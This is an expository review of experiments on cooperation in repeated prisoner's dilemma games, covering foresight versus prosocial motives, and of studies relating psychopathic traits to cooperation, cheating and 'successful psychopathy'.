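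In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) gave 266 students in New York much more practice, between 23 and 77 games each. Players earned 50 points for defecting on a cooperator, 12 for cooperating with a defector, 25 each if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 each if both cooperated, depending on the session. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game.

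| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Cooperation at δ = 0.5 | Cooperation at δ = 0.75 | Lowest δ at which cooperation is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 10% | 26% | 0.72 |
| 40 | 19% | 61% | 0.40 |
| 48 | 39% | 85% | 0.08 |

In the students' first game, these rates had ranged only from 34% to 57%. They diverged as the students learned which choices paid more. In the one condition where selfish players could not sustain cooperation (top left), the rate fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% later, so most of whatever goodwill the students had at the start was gone after an hour of losing money.

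### Why cooperation fails where it would pay

The other five conditions support the argument from foresight less well. Selfish players could have sustained cooperation in all five, but more than half of first moves were cooperative in only two. The survey shows the same pattern on a larger scale. By their seventh game, 49% of players opened with cooperation where it was an equilibrium, compared with 14% where it was not. That difference is large, but about half the players still opened with defection where mutual cooperation would have left them better off.

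The main reason seems to be doubt about the partner, like Rose's doubt about Bill's strategy. With a payoff of 32 and δ = 0.75, cooperation is an equilibrium, but to cooperate, a selfish player would need to be 81% sure that the partner was playing grim rather than always defecting. Few people can be that sure of a stranger, and only 26% cooperated. With a payoff of 48, the same player would need to be only 16% sure, and 85% cooperated. With practice, cooperation fell from 31% to 22% where the necessary confidence was above one half, and rose from 47% to 71% where it was below.

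This makes one of the disappointing cells in the table look quite reasonable. At δ = 0.5 and a payoff of 48, players needed to be at least 38% confident that the other player would cooperate to justify cooperating themselves, and 39% of players cooperated. Someone who guessed that rate correctly would have gained almost nothing by choosing one action over the other.

The same doubt explains why the loss from being cheated matters, although it does not appear in the threshold formula. In one experiment that the survey covers, a player who cooperated with a defector lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained them. Cooperation was an equilibrium, because δ was 0.75 and the threshold was 0.5, but by the survey's formula a player had to be 80% sure that the partner would cooperate for cooperation to be worthwhile. Very few players cooperated. In another experiment, where δ was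 0.875 and the loss from being cheated was small, a player had to be only 5% sure, and cooperation was very common.

These expectations depend partly on luck. According to the survey, people are 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round of a game if their partner in the previous game did so, though they are usually now playing with someone else. They are 6 points more likely to do so if their previous game happened to last fifteen rounds rather than five. Two groups that start out similar can therefore end up with one mostly cooperating and the other mostly defecting.

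Intelligence may help players see what they can gain by cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe an early version of a study by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos, published in 2019, which sorted people into two groups by their scores on an intelligence test. When δ was high, the groups behaved alike in their first game, but only the high scorers learned to cooperate. When δ was lower, the groups did not diverge this way. If the high scorers had cooperated because they were kinder, they should have cooperated more in both cases, so the pattern fits foresight better than kindness. But this was a single study, and Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey lists intelligence among the traits without a robust effect on cooperation.

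### Do generous people cooperate more?

All this shows that people respond to incentives, but not that the cooperators were selfish, because a considerate person may also stop cooperating when it means giving up too much. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) therefore measured the same people's generosity in a separate task.

Their 278 subjects, mostly students from the Boston area, first played a series of repeated games with δ = 7/8, so a game lasted eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the session. The computer reversed each move with probability one in eight. Players learned when their own move had been reversed but not when their partner's had, so they could not be certain that a partner's defection was deliberate.

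The players then played a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a stranger who has no say. Each player had $6 to divide with someone the experimenters would recruit later, who would get nothing else. Economists often use this game to measure altruism because a gift can bring the giver no return. About 45% of the players gave something, and the average gift was $1.07, on the low side for such experiments.

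At the lowest ratio, people who gave money away cooperated more in the repeated game, by an estimated 16 percentage points over all rounds. At the three higher ratios, the difference was about 4 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance. People who kept all the money were more likely to be constant defectors at the lowest ratio but, if anything, less likely at the higher ratios. This is roughly what one would expect of selfish people who understood the game.

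The lowest ratio was the only one at which selfish players could not sustain cooperation, and this was because of the errors. Without errors, the threshold for payoffs like these is the cost divided by the benefit, which is 2/3 at a ratio of 1.5 and well below 7/8. With the errors, even two players who both intended to cooperate would see at least one move reversed in nearly a quarter of all rounds, so they would keep triggering any threatened retaliation by accident. Generosity therefore made a difference in relationships that were long enough for selfish cooperation but had too many misunderstandings. Many real relationships between neighbours and colleagues may be like this.

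The players' own explanations also pointed to gain. When Dreber and colleagues asked why they had cooperated, about three-quarters or more rated "earning the most points in the long run" above helping the other player, whatever had happened in the previous round. Most also rated it above doing the morally right thing. Altruism alone could not easily explain the players' behaviour. Valuing a partner's dollar at 22 cents of their own would account fairly well for how they played at the lowest ratio. But at a ratio of 4, people with that preference should have cooperated almost regardless of what their partners did, and few players did so.

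Selfishness also doesn't explain who defected when cooperating earned more. At the ratio of 4, about 23% of players always defected. Given how the others played, this strategy earned about 21 units a game, while a player who retaliated only after two defections in a row could expect nearly 30. Dreber and colleagues suspect that the constant defectors misjudged their partners. This mistake can last because someone who always defects never finds out how others would have responded to cooperation.

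There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Only 72 people played at the lowest ratio, and the difference between that ratio and the others is statistically significant only after adjusting for traits such as age and gender. A missing correlation is also weaker evidence than it seems. When cooperation pays, selfish people have a reason to cooperate, and generous people have that reason as well as their concern for others. Both groups may therefore cooperate equally often, even though the generous would have cooperated for a smaller gain. Giving money to a passive stranger also differs from refusing to cheat someone who has just cooperated with you, and a person who wouldn't give might well refuse to cheat.

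### When players know that the round is the last

A more direct method is to test whether people still cooperate when there are no future rounds. Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, did this with Dutch students in a game where one player moved first and the other replied. Each player chose in advance what to do if the round was the last and what to do if it was not. The second player also chose a reply to each possible move by the first. A second player who chooses not to return cooperation in the last round cannot be motivated by fear that the first player will defect, because that choice applies only if the first player has cooperated.

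Players chose to cooperate 48% of the time when the game would continue and 15% of the time when it would not. Among the second players, the choices broke down like this:

| Second player's choice | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% |
| Return cooperation only if the game continues | 33% |
| Return cooperation even in the last round | 6% |
| Always cooperate | under 5% |
| Other combinations | 13% |

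The second row is purely strategic cooperation, which accounted for 57% of everything that second players did for their partners. Returning cooperation in the last round, or cooperating regardless, accounted for another 31%.

Selfish players who knew each other to be selfish could not have sustained cooperation in this game, because that required a δ of at least 0.61 and δ was 0.6. But Kreps and colleagues' argument that a selfish player can gain by imitating a reciprocator still applies. Under some simplifying assumptions, Reuben and Suetens calculate that a selfish second player earns more by cooperating until the last round if more than 2.8% of first players genuinely return cooperation. Judging by the second players, about 6% did. So a small minority with prosocial motives may have been enough to make cooperation worthwhile for a much larger number of selfish players.

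The main experiment had a small sample of 30 people in the second player's role, each of whom played just one repeated game. Still, a quite different experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2014) used a game in which a pair of payoffs is proposed at random each round. The total is always positive, but one player may lose money, and either player can veto the proposal, leaving both with nothing. Accepting a loss is a favour, which the other player may return when the loss would be theirs. They found that most such sacrifices fitted selfish, forward-looking play, although a partner's past kindness also had some influence. According to the survey, players who could plan separately for a last round tended to treat it more like a one-shot game.

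Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, investigated what motivates people who keep cooperating. Canadian students played games of exactly five rounds in which the stakes shrank by a fixed proportion each round. In the steepest version, each round was worth a quarter of the one before. Cheating a cooperator gained a player 2 dollars in the first round but only about 2 points, or less than one Canadian cent, in the fifth. Even slight satisfaction from cooperating would outweigh that last gain, though a selfish player would still cheat to get it.

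Cooperation in the last round was more common when the stakes had shrunk further. Ordinary altruism does not predict this, because the benefit to the partner shrinks with the stakes. A satisfaction that does not depend on the stakes would predict it. Chakraborty considers two such satisfactions, a sense of duty, which would make people cooperate whatever their partner did, and a liking for mutual cooperation itself, which gives no satisfaction if the partner defects. Since players mostly copied their partner's last move, he estimates that hardly anyone (1% to 4%) acted from duty, while 36% to 45% liked mutual cooperation, 6% to 20% were altruists and 40% to 49% were selfish.

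These shares depend on his list of possible motives and on how he models beliefs. They also give little information about how strong the motives are, because the experiment counts any motive worth more than a cent as prosocial. A motive worth only slightly more than that would not stop many people from stealing from a till.

### Sorting people by motive

A large recent experiment casts doubt on earlier evidence that prosocial motives have only a minor influence on repeated games. In *Social preferences under the shadow of the future*, Kölle, Quercia and Tripodi (2025) argue that earlier researchers found little influence because they let selfish and prosocial people play together. In mixed groups, a selfish person may cooperate to profit from the others' goodwill, while a person who wants to cooperate only with cooperators may give up after meeting a few cheats. The two then behave similarly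 despite their different motives.

Kölle and colleagues used a one-shot game to separate prosocial people from selfish ones. Participants said what they would do if the other player had already cooperated. Those who would cooperate in return counted as prosocial, and those who would defect counted as selfish. The participants then played twenty repeated games in groups of ten. Some groups contained only prosocial people, some only selfish people and some a mixture. In the main experiment, everyone knew what kind of group they were in.

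The payoffs had the same proportions as those at Dreber and colleagues' lowest ratio, but the game had no errors. δ was 0.6, just below the threshold of 0.67, so a purely selfish group should not have been able to sustain cooperation. The selfish groups cooperated 18% of the time, and the prosocial groups 72%. When the experimenters did not announce who was in which group, the rates were 22% and 68%, so the announcement did not cause the gap. The two types did not differ in intelligence or attitude to risk, but the prosocial people were more inclined to follow rules in a separate task.

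This is good evidence that prosocial motives can sustain cooperation where self-interest does not. But a fairly weak preference for honest dealing could have been enough, because cooperating cost a prosocial player at most about 2.50 euros a game. If the partner plays grim, steady cooperation in this game is worth 37.50 euros on average, while defecting at once is worth 40.

In a further experiment, Kölle and colleagues raised δ until selfish players could sustain cooperation too. Cooperation in the selfish groups more than doubled, to 40%, but the prosocial groups reached 85%. If foresight alone were enough, the gap should have closed or nearly closed. Doubt about the partner may again explain why it didn't. People who would refuse to cheat a cooperator even in a single round only have to believe that the others feel the same way, whereas selfish people have to believe that the others see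 the value of future cooperation, expect them to see it too, and will act on it.

Dreber and colleagues' result conflicts with this one less than it first appears to. In a mixed population where cooperation pays, generosity is a weak predictor of whether someone will cooperate, but the population might still cooperate less if the generous people left.

### Is one-shot cooperation only a habit?

People also cooperate anonymously with strangers in games played only once, where self-interest gives them no reason to. In Dal Bó's one-shot games, 26% of choices in the first match were cooperative. Nearly half of Dreber and colleagues' players gave money to somebody they would never meet.

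Those who think people are basically strategic can reply that people bring their everyday habits into the laboratory. In everyday life, almost any dealing may have consequences later, and people get used to behaving accordingly. They do the same in the laboratory, although the reason for it has gone. Dal Bó suggests something like this when he writes that people learn very early in life that what they do today may affect how others treat them tomorrow.

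Adam Bear and David Rand modelled this idea in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016). Their agents face a mixture of one-shot and repeated games. An agent can act on a gut response, which is the same in both kinds of game, or give up some of its payoff to work out which kind it is in. If repeated games are rare, evolution favours agents who always defect. If they are common enough, it favours agents whose gut response is to cooperate, but who defect if they think and find that the game is one-shot. In this model, thinking never turns a defector into a cooperator in a one-shot game. The model shows how a habit of cooperating could benefit an agent overall across a lifetime of one-shot and repeated dealings, but not that human kindness has this origin.

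Over ten matches, the cooperation rate in Dal Bó's one-shot games fell from 26% to 5%. This fits the view that one-shot cooperation is a habit, which should fade as people get used to games that are not repeated. But a concern for fairness would produce much the same decline, because someone who is willing to cooperate with cooperators has good reason to stop after meeting three defectors in a row, even if they have not unlearned a habit.

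Another test is whether a habit formed in one game carries over into a different one. Dreber and colleagues cite an experiment by Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand in which it did. People who had just played repeated games where cooperation was either very common (about 85%) or rare (about 15%) behaved quite differently in a dictator game. Since the dictator game was the same for everyone, the difference must have come from the games they had just played. Dreber and colleagues found no such effect in their own data, but their conditions differed much less, with opening cooperation of 54% at the lowest ratio and 75% to 79% at the others. So recent experience seems to shape generosity, at least when the experience is strong enough.

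Habit does not seem to explain all of this cooperation. Reuben and Suetens asked each player for one choice in case the game continued and another in case it ended, so players could hardly overlook the last round. Yet second players chose to return cooperation in that round 21% of the time. A habit that wears off with practice is even less able to explain why Bavarian church members paid a tax that nobody enforced, because they had a chance to unlearn the habit every year.

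Habit and concern for others may also be less separate than this debate suggests. Someone who learned to share as a child because it brought rewards may now sincerely want to share. That motive is prosocial in the sense used here, wherever it came from. An agent that cares only about its own gain would still notice that the game was one-shot and defect.

How many people count as selfish depends a great deal on how consistently selfish they have to be. Selfish behaviour is common in a single experiment. In Reuben and Suetens's game, 44% of second players' choices were to defect whatever the first player did, and Chakraborty classes 40% to 49% of his students as selfish. Far fewer people behave selfishly every time. In *In Search of Homo economicus* (2014), Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues had 446 residents of fairly wealthy Tokyo suburbs play several economic games. Only 31, or 7%, kept everything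 for themselves throughout. These people tended to have high IQs and to think before they decided. Another 39 were almost as selfish, but seem to have made their selfish choices on impulse.

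## Do people with strong psychopathic traits cooperate when it pays?

Yamagishi and colleagues picked out selfish people by how they behaved in games. Most psychologists instead measure how callous and impulsive people are first, then watch how they play. If foresight is enough to make people cooperate, callous people with good self-control should cheat more than others when they can do so without penalty, but cooperate about as much as others when cheating would leave them worse off later.

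### Measuring the traits

Clinicians can score offenders on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, but students mostly fill in questionnaires such as the Levenson scale, which asks whether they "often admire a really clever scam". Two other questionnaires divide the traits differently:

| Questionnaire | Closest to the callous component | Closest to the impulsive component | Third factor |
|---|---|---|---|
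| Levenson scale | Primary psychopathy | Secondary psychopathy | None |
| Psychopathic Personality Inventory | Coldheartedness | Self-centred impulsivity | Fearless dominance |
| Triarchic measure | Meanness | Disinhibition | Boldness |

Fearless dominance and boldness both mean roughly that someone stays calm under pressure and is socially assertive, which a kind person can also be.

The columns match only loosely. The inventory's impulsivity factor includes "Machiavellian egocentricity", a willingness to exploit others that sounds more callous than impulsive. Among 30 people who completed both the Levenson scale and the inventory, the two impulsivity scores had a correlation of only 0.14, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Two experiments on "impulsivity" may therefore be about rather different people.

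### Experiments that found less cooperation

The best-known experiment, reported in *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008), compared 24 psychopathic patients from two German forensic hospitals with 24 men from the general population. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths* (Noll, Endrass and colleagues, 2012) describes the design and repeats it with 28 bank traders. Each participant imagined a 40-day water shortage. Every day he could collect only his own ration or take his neighbour's as well. If neither stole, each got 5 litres. If only one stole, he got 8 and the other got nothing. If both stole, each got 1. The neighbour was a computer program that stole only after the participant had stolen twice in a row.

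Ten of the 24 patients stole at least once, compared with two of the 24 other men. But stealing was the clever choice here, because the program ignored any single theft. A player who stole every other day would average 6.5 litres a day instead of 5. The best possible total was 263 litres, and the patients averaged 205. Fourteen of them never stole and got exactly 200, so the ten who did steal averaged about 212. That was 12 litres more than they would have got from steady cooperation, while their neighbour lost about 45. The patients were more willing to cheat than the other men, but as a group they were poor at working out when cheating would benefit them.

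The traders stole more than the patients. Of the 28 traders, 22 stole at least once, and each of those 22 gained only about 2 litres while the neighbour lost 66. The traders scored well below the patients overall on the inventory. They knew the results of the earlier experiment before they played, and some may have been trying to beat the psychopaths. Still, their results show that people can defect a great deal out of competitiveness, without strong psychopathic traits and without much benefit to themselves.

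Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, used a less forgiving opponent. Thirty people from Emory University, half of them women, played two games of 20 rounds in a brain scanner. They thought they were playing against two people they had just met, but a computer chose their opponents' moves. It always returned cooperation, and it answered defection with defection two-thirds of the time, so breaking off cooperation was risky.

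Across the whole group, psychopathic traits had no significant relation to how often people cooperated. Among the men, however, Levenson scores correlated with cooperation at −0.58, and high scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated. In the group as a whole, high scorers more often cooperated in rounds when the computer defected, mainly because the computer was responding to their earlier defection.

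This result counts against the idea that callous people cooperate when it pays, but it comes from only 15 men. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to −0.8. The same men's scores on the Psychopathic Personality Inventory were not related to cooperation, and neither questionnaire was significantly related to it among the women.

The brain scans suggest one reason why callous people might be bad at cooperating when it pays. When the computer defected on a cooperating player, high scorers showed a weaker response in the amygdala, a region involved in learning from unpleasant experiences. Rilling and colleagues propose that high scorers mind such outcomes less and are therefore slower to learn to avoid them. If so, callousness and foresight are not fully independent, because someone who hardly feels a punishment may not take it into account next time.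 But in the amygdala as a whole, the effect appeared only with one of the two partners, whom the researchers had assigned to a different "team". High scorers also reported about as much anger and guilt as everyone else.

Balafoutas and colleagues had 105 prisoners in Greece play a prisoner's dilemma only once, so cooperating could not pay. Even so, 55% cooperated, and those who defected had higher psychopathy scores. Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011), in *The psychopath's dilemma*, also found less cooperation in one-shot games, especially among people high in Machiavellian egocentricity. We would expect both results if callous people lack prosocial motives, but we can't tell from them whether the same people would have cooperated with a partner they were going to meet again.

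Not every experiment found a difference. In 1976, Cathy Widom had 32 psychopathic men play 60 rounds. According to Noll and colleagues, she concluded that they cooperated as much as the men she compared them with.

### Signs of calculation

The psychologist Linda Mealey predicted that callous psychopaths would almost always cheat, while impulsive ones would adjust to circumstances. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games* describes her view and notes that it does not fit well with the usual picture of callous psychopaths as skilled manipulators.

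Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, found nearly the opposite among students. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013) describes the experiment. In it, 105 students chatted for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. Then, without warning, each student had to choose, for each of the other two, whether to keep $3 or pass it to that person, who would receive $6. If both members of a pair passed the money on, each earned $6, and if only one did, the one who kept it earned $9.

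Students passed the money on in 66% of their choices. Those with high callous scores were more selective, and less likely to pass it to someone who had interrupted them often or with whom they had found no common ground, such as a shared friend or subject of study. Gervais and colleagues see this as a strategy of cheating people who are unlikely to be useful later. Other students did not seem to recognize the high scorers. *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (Ellwood, 2021) reports that they were no more likely to expect high scorers to defect, or to defect on them.

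But someone who calculated carefully would have kept the money every time. The experimenters gave one person in each group a random payment, so nobody could work out from their own earnings who had cheated them. Being generous to a likely future friend therefore had no later benefit. The callous students may have been following a habit of treating people better when they might meet again, which usually serves them well. Or they may have liked some people more than others. Irritation could also explain why they defected on people who kept interrupting.

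A repeated game against varied opponents is a more direct test, because a player who calculated well would exploit the lenient ones and cooperate with the harsh ones. In Baggio's thesis, *The Influence of Opponent Strategy and Psychopathic Traits on Point Gains*, 177 undergraduates played long games against computer opponents that ranged from very harsh to very lenient. Overall, the students cooperated more with lenient opponents. Baggio found no sign that students with stronger psychopathic traits adapted differently to their opponents, although those high in fearless dominance tended to score more points in the second half of each game.

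Balbuena and colleagues describe a later article by Baggio and Stephen Benning differently, saying that fearless dominance helped players against forgiving opponents and hurt them against harsh ones. Even on that account, the fearless players did not adapt well, since a player who recognized a harsh opponent and responded sensibly should not have done worse than other people.

Researchers have also tested whether callous people behave better when a partner can retaliate. In *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits*, people imagined dividing money with a stranger. Those with high callous scores offered less in the dictator game and also in the ultimatum game, where the stranger could punish them by rejecting the offer. In *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal*, people with high callous scores made more unfair choices whether or not the partner could take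 revenge. Neither result suggests that they weighed the risk of retaliation carefully, though a low offer can still be a reasonable gamble if the recipient is likely to accept it.

### Real partners and real money

In most of the repeated games above, the opponent was a computer. Balbuena and colleagues had their male students play each other, 31 from the top quarter on the Levenson scale and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each student played 40 rounds with one partner. There were 13 mixed pairs, nine pairs of high scorers and eight pairs of low scorers. Players received $5 for taking part, plus one cent per point.

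The payoffs were 5, 2.5, 1 and 0, instead of the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. With this lower reward for mutual cooperation, two players who take turns exploiting each other earn as much as two who always cooperate. Balbuena and colleagues chose it so that a player could make up for an accidental defection by letting the other defect in the next round. But it also weakens the incentive to cooperate. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates gets 5 and then 0, the same total as from two rounds of mutual cooperation, so a single act of retaliation only cancels the gain from defecting.

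High scorers did not defect significantly more than low scorers. Their estimated odds of defecting were 1.35 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.47, so the experiment can't rule out a substantial difference in either direction. Pairs of low scorers defected about as much as pairs of high scorers. Two players together earn 5 points in a round unless both defect, in which case they earn 2. The average earnings therefore imply that both players defected in about 44% of all rounds, so low psychopathy scores evidently did not guarantee much cooperation.

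The groups differed more in how they responded to their partners:

| Chance that the player defects | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| After the partner defected | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| In the first round, or after the partner cooperated | 0.42 | 0.45 |

The difference in retaliation was statistically significant, but the difference in unprovoked defection was not. The test seems to have treated each round as separate evidence, even though the 2,400 choices came from 60 people and each person's choices tend to be similar. The difference in retaliation is therefore less certain than it looks.

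Balbuena and colleagues argue that high scorers may promote cooperation, because partners learn that defecting brings harsh punishment. The figures in the table allow a rough check. Suppose a selfish partner plays someone who defects at these rates. After the opening round, the partner earns on average:

| Partner's behaviour | Points per round against a high scorer | Points per round against a low scorer |
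|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.45 | 1.38 |
| Always defects | 1.88 | 2.28 |

Always defecting earns more than always cooperating in both cases, but high scorers' extra retaliation cuts that advantage roughly in half. High scorers paired with each other should have deterred one another most, but those pairs did not cooperate more than other pairs. Balbuena and colleagues did not ask players why they retaliated, so the motive could have been revenge or self-protection.

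### Did the high scorers earn more?

Balbuena and colleagues report that people who scored high on psychopathic traits earned more than low scorers, but the two groups' raw points were nearly equal, at 73.5 and 74.0. The advantage appears only in a statistical model, which estimates that high scorers earned an extra 0.54 points per round, or nearly 22 points over 40 rounds.

The 0.54-point gain applies only to high scorers who faced a low scorer, because the model has a separate term for pairs of high scorers. When the model's terms are added up, high scorers who faced each other earned 0.17 points per round less than low scorers who faced each other. Since 18 of the 31 high scorers faced another high scorer, the gains and losses nearly cancel. In the mixed pairs, the low scorers also earned 0.33 points per round more than low scorers who faced each other, so the high scorers earned about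 0.2 points per round more than their partners.

The model also adjusts for whether the player defected in that round, so it compares the earnings of high and low scorers who made the same move. This doesn't show whether people with these traits earn more overall. If the traits affect earnings by changing how often people defect, the adjustment removes that effect.

### What the simulations add

Balbuena and colleagues also used the defection rates to simulate how the two styles of play would spread if more successful players became more common. They started with 90% of the population playing like the low scorers, 5% like the high scorers and 5% using tit-for-tat, and tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs. Over 40 rounds, it earned 78 points against the low scorers' style, slightly less than the 80 points the low scorers' style earned against itself. When tit-for-tat played the high scorers'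 style, each earned 74. But tit-for-tat earned 100 against copies of itself, while neither player earned more than 81 in any pairing of the human styles.

They then replaced tit-for-tat with a less reliable version, which defected without provocation 15% of the time and left 15% of defections unpunished. This time the high scorers' style took over in every run, though its advantage was only one point over 40 rounds. It earned 81 points against the low scorers' style, which earned 80 against itself. It earned 75 against itself, while the low scorers' style earned 74 against it. One point was worth one cent in the experiment, but the advantage was enough because it built up over an average of 57,000 generations.

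The defection rates that produced this advantage are estimates from 60 students, and the difference in unprovoked defection may be due to chance. The simulation also assumes that everyone in a group plays the same way and never learns. It shows that a slightly more retaliatory style could spread where no one reliably reciprocates, even though pairs who both play that way earn less than pairs of low scorers. It is not evidence that callous people foresee the consequences of cheating.

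### Cheating when punishment is likely

*Duplicity Among the Dark Triad* (Jones and Paulhus, 2017) tested the effect of punishment more directly and distinguished psychopathy from Machiavellianism. Its psychopathy scale measures impulsiveness as well as callousness, so people high in Machiavellianism, who are manipulative and cynical but more patient, may be closer to the selfish but prudent agent.

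In the first experiment, 292 online workers could win a 25-cent bonus on the toss of a virtual coin. They saw a message saying that a software fault allowed extra tosses, with a request to be fair and toss only once. The first two tosses always lost and the third always won. Nobody appeared to be checking, and 13% tossed again. People high in either trait were more likely to do so.

In the second experiment, with 441 workers, half saw a warning that there would be random checks and that cheats would have their work rejected. A rejection damages a worker's record and can make it harder to find more work on the site. The warning reduced cheating from 17% to 10%. It also changed who cheated:

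| Correlation with cheating | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Psychopathy | 0.17 | 0.15 |

People high in Machiavellianism seem to have cheated when it was safe and stopped when it was risky, as the argument from foresight predicts. People high in psychopathy seem to have kept cheating when it was risky, endangering their record for 25 cents. But the evidence for this difference is weaker than it may appear. Under the warning, the difference between the two traits' correlations with cheating was only marginally significant, and so was the effect of psychopathy once Jones and Paulhus controlled for the other traits. Only about a tenth of the people in that condition cheated.

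A third experiment, with 501 workers, tested whether the Machiavellians' restraint depends on self-control. Some participants first watched a foreign-language interview while trying to ignore the subtitles, a task meant to tire their self-control. Machiavellianism was more strongly linked to cheating among participants who did this task. Other researchers have had trouble reproducing this kind of tiring effect, so the result should be treated with caution. In a fourth experiment, 254 workers reported how many rounds of a guessing game they had won, knowing their pay depended on the answer. Only 8% exaggerated, but both traits predicted who did, each with a correlation of 0.24, which suggests that being a planner as well as callous doesn't make someone honest when lying looks safe.

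### Which component matters more?

When cooperation brings no later reward, callousness seems to matter more than impulsiveness. The clearest evidence comes from a second game that Balafoutas and colleagues ran in the Greek prisons. One prisoner could trust another, which doubled the money between them to 40 euros. The second could then split it equally or keep 35 euros for himself. Those who kept 35 averaged 41 on the callous items, compared with 33 for those who split the money equally, while their impulsive scores hardly differed. The second prisoner knew that the first had trusted him and had nothing to gain by sharing, so his choice depended mainly on whether he cared about being fair.

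In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma at the same prisons, defectors scored higher on both components. In a third game, prisoners in the role of official who accepted the larger bribe also scored higher on both, but that comparison covers only 23 people. Those who chose the better project instead averaged 15.7 on the callous items, below the scale's minimum of 16, so some answers are probably missing.

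The evidence from repeated games is much less clear. In Rilling and colleagues' study of 15 men, cooperation correlated at −0.60 with the callous score and only −0.30 with the impulsive score. In a much larger experiment, impulsiveness seemed to matter more than callousness. For *When do psychopathic traits affect cooperative behaviour?* (2019), Martina Testori and colleagues had 314 people play 15 rounds online as shopkeepers, who could sell at the standard price or undercut the shop next door. People high in disinhibition were less likely to keep cooperating from one round to the next, while meanness had no significant effect. No psychopathic trait significantly affected the overall rate of cooperation.

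However, people who are mean also tend to be disinhibited. The correlation in this sample was 0.66, which makes it hard to tell which trait is responsible. The result also depended on the statistical method. A common alternative would have made disinhibition look strongly related to overall cooperation, but it fitted the data badly.

More than half of the players were also sure, correctly, that they were facing a computer. Like the neighbour in the water game, it kept cooperating after a single defection, so defecting every other round earned 3.5 points per round instead of 3. The disinhibited players' failure to keep cooperating was therefore not necessarily a mistake. In a similar experiment with 192 people and 30 rounds, *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (Testori, Harris and colleagues, 2019) found no effect of impulsivity on cooperation,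 but fearless dominance slightly reduced it.

Callous people may also cooperate less because they distrust others, since cooperating with a stranger requires some confidence that he will do the same. The evidence for this is also mixed. In the Greek prisons, psychopathic traits made no difference to whether people trusted. PsyPost's *Brain wave monitoring reveals how psychopathic traits disrupt trust and reward* reports on an experiment in which 22 people who scored high on psychopathic traits trusted less often over 150 rounds than 22 low scorers. But their partner was a program that paid back half the time whatever they did, so they could not build a relationship with it.

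Callousness appears to remove a reason to cooperate when nothing else rewards cooperation. Impulsiveness may also make people ignore rewards for cooperating, but this claim has weaker support. It depends largely on Jones and Paulhus's contrast between two kinds of callous people, and Rilling and colleagues' result is evidence against it.

Small samples are one reason for the conflicting results. Jones and Paulhus cite a review of social and personality psychology in which the average effect was a correlation of 0.21. An experiment needs about 173 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Rilling and colleagues tested 30 people. Balbuena and colleagues made better use of their 60 participants by choosing people from the extremes, but that left only about 30 in each group.

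Students may also be a better sample than critics assume, at least judging by questionnaire scores. The high scorers in Balbuena and colleagues' experiment averaged 40 on the callous items, about the same as the prisoners who betrayed another's trust. The scores may be similar partly because prisoners answer less frankly. Balafoutas and colleagues suspected that some of their prisoners doubted the researchers were independent of the prison and answered to make a good impression.

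The low stakes are a more serious limitation. In Balbuena and colleagues' study, two students who always cooperated would each have earned only 60 cents more than two who always defected. The patients in the water game played for imaginary litres. When so little is at stake, a callous person may not bother to plan carefully, and an impulsive person loses little by failing to. Outside the laboratory, cheating can get someone fired or imprisoned, possibly years later, so poor foresight is likely to do much more damage.

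## Do self-controlled psychopaths do better in life than impulsive ones?

Many psychologists think that callous people with good self-control often do well in life, while impulsive ones tend to lose their jobs or go to prison. This seems to support the argument from foresight, because neither group cares much about others, yet the group that thinks ahead appears to behave better and benefit from it.

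Psychologists call people in the more fortunate group "successful psychopaths". In *Successful Psychopathy*, Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2015) applied the term to people who have many of the core features of psychopathy and still succeed. They warned that there was little rigorous evidence so far that the traits ever bring success. Researchers had long studied psychopathy mainly in prisons, where they were unlikely to meet anyone who was doing well. They later began to look for people with these traits in the general population because, as the psychologist Désiré Palmen told Knowable Magazine, "most psychopathic individuals just live around us".

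Studies define success differently. For a young offender it can mean not committing another crime, for an employee a good salary, and for a manager a promotion. Some definitions are also nearly circular. *The Development and Validation of the Successful Psychopathy Scale* describes successful psychopathy as a set of traits that are mostly useful in daily life but may also be callous and manipulative. If a questionnaire measures useful traits, we should expect high scorers to do well.

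### Why some psychopathic people succeed

Lilienfeld and colleagues distinguish three explanations. Each has different implications for a selfish agent with foresight:

| Explanation | What is different about successful psychopaths | What their success implies about an agent with no prosocial motives |
|---|---|---|
| Milder traits ("differential severity") | They have less of every psychopathic trait | Very little, because they may also care more about others |
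| A different mix ("differential configuration") | They may be just as callous, but they are bolder or less impulsive | Callousness need not hold someone back |
| Something that restrains the traits ("moderated expression") | They have the same traits, but an advantage such as intelligence or a good upbringing changes how they behave | Such an agent can do well if it has the same advantage |

According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, the evidence fits the second explanation. *Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tests all three explanations and four combinations of them.

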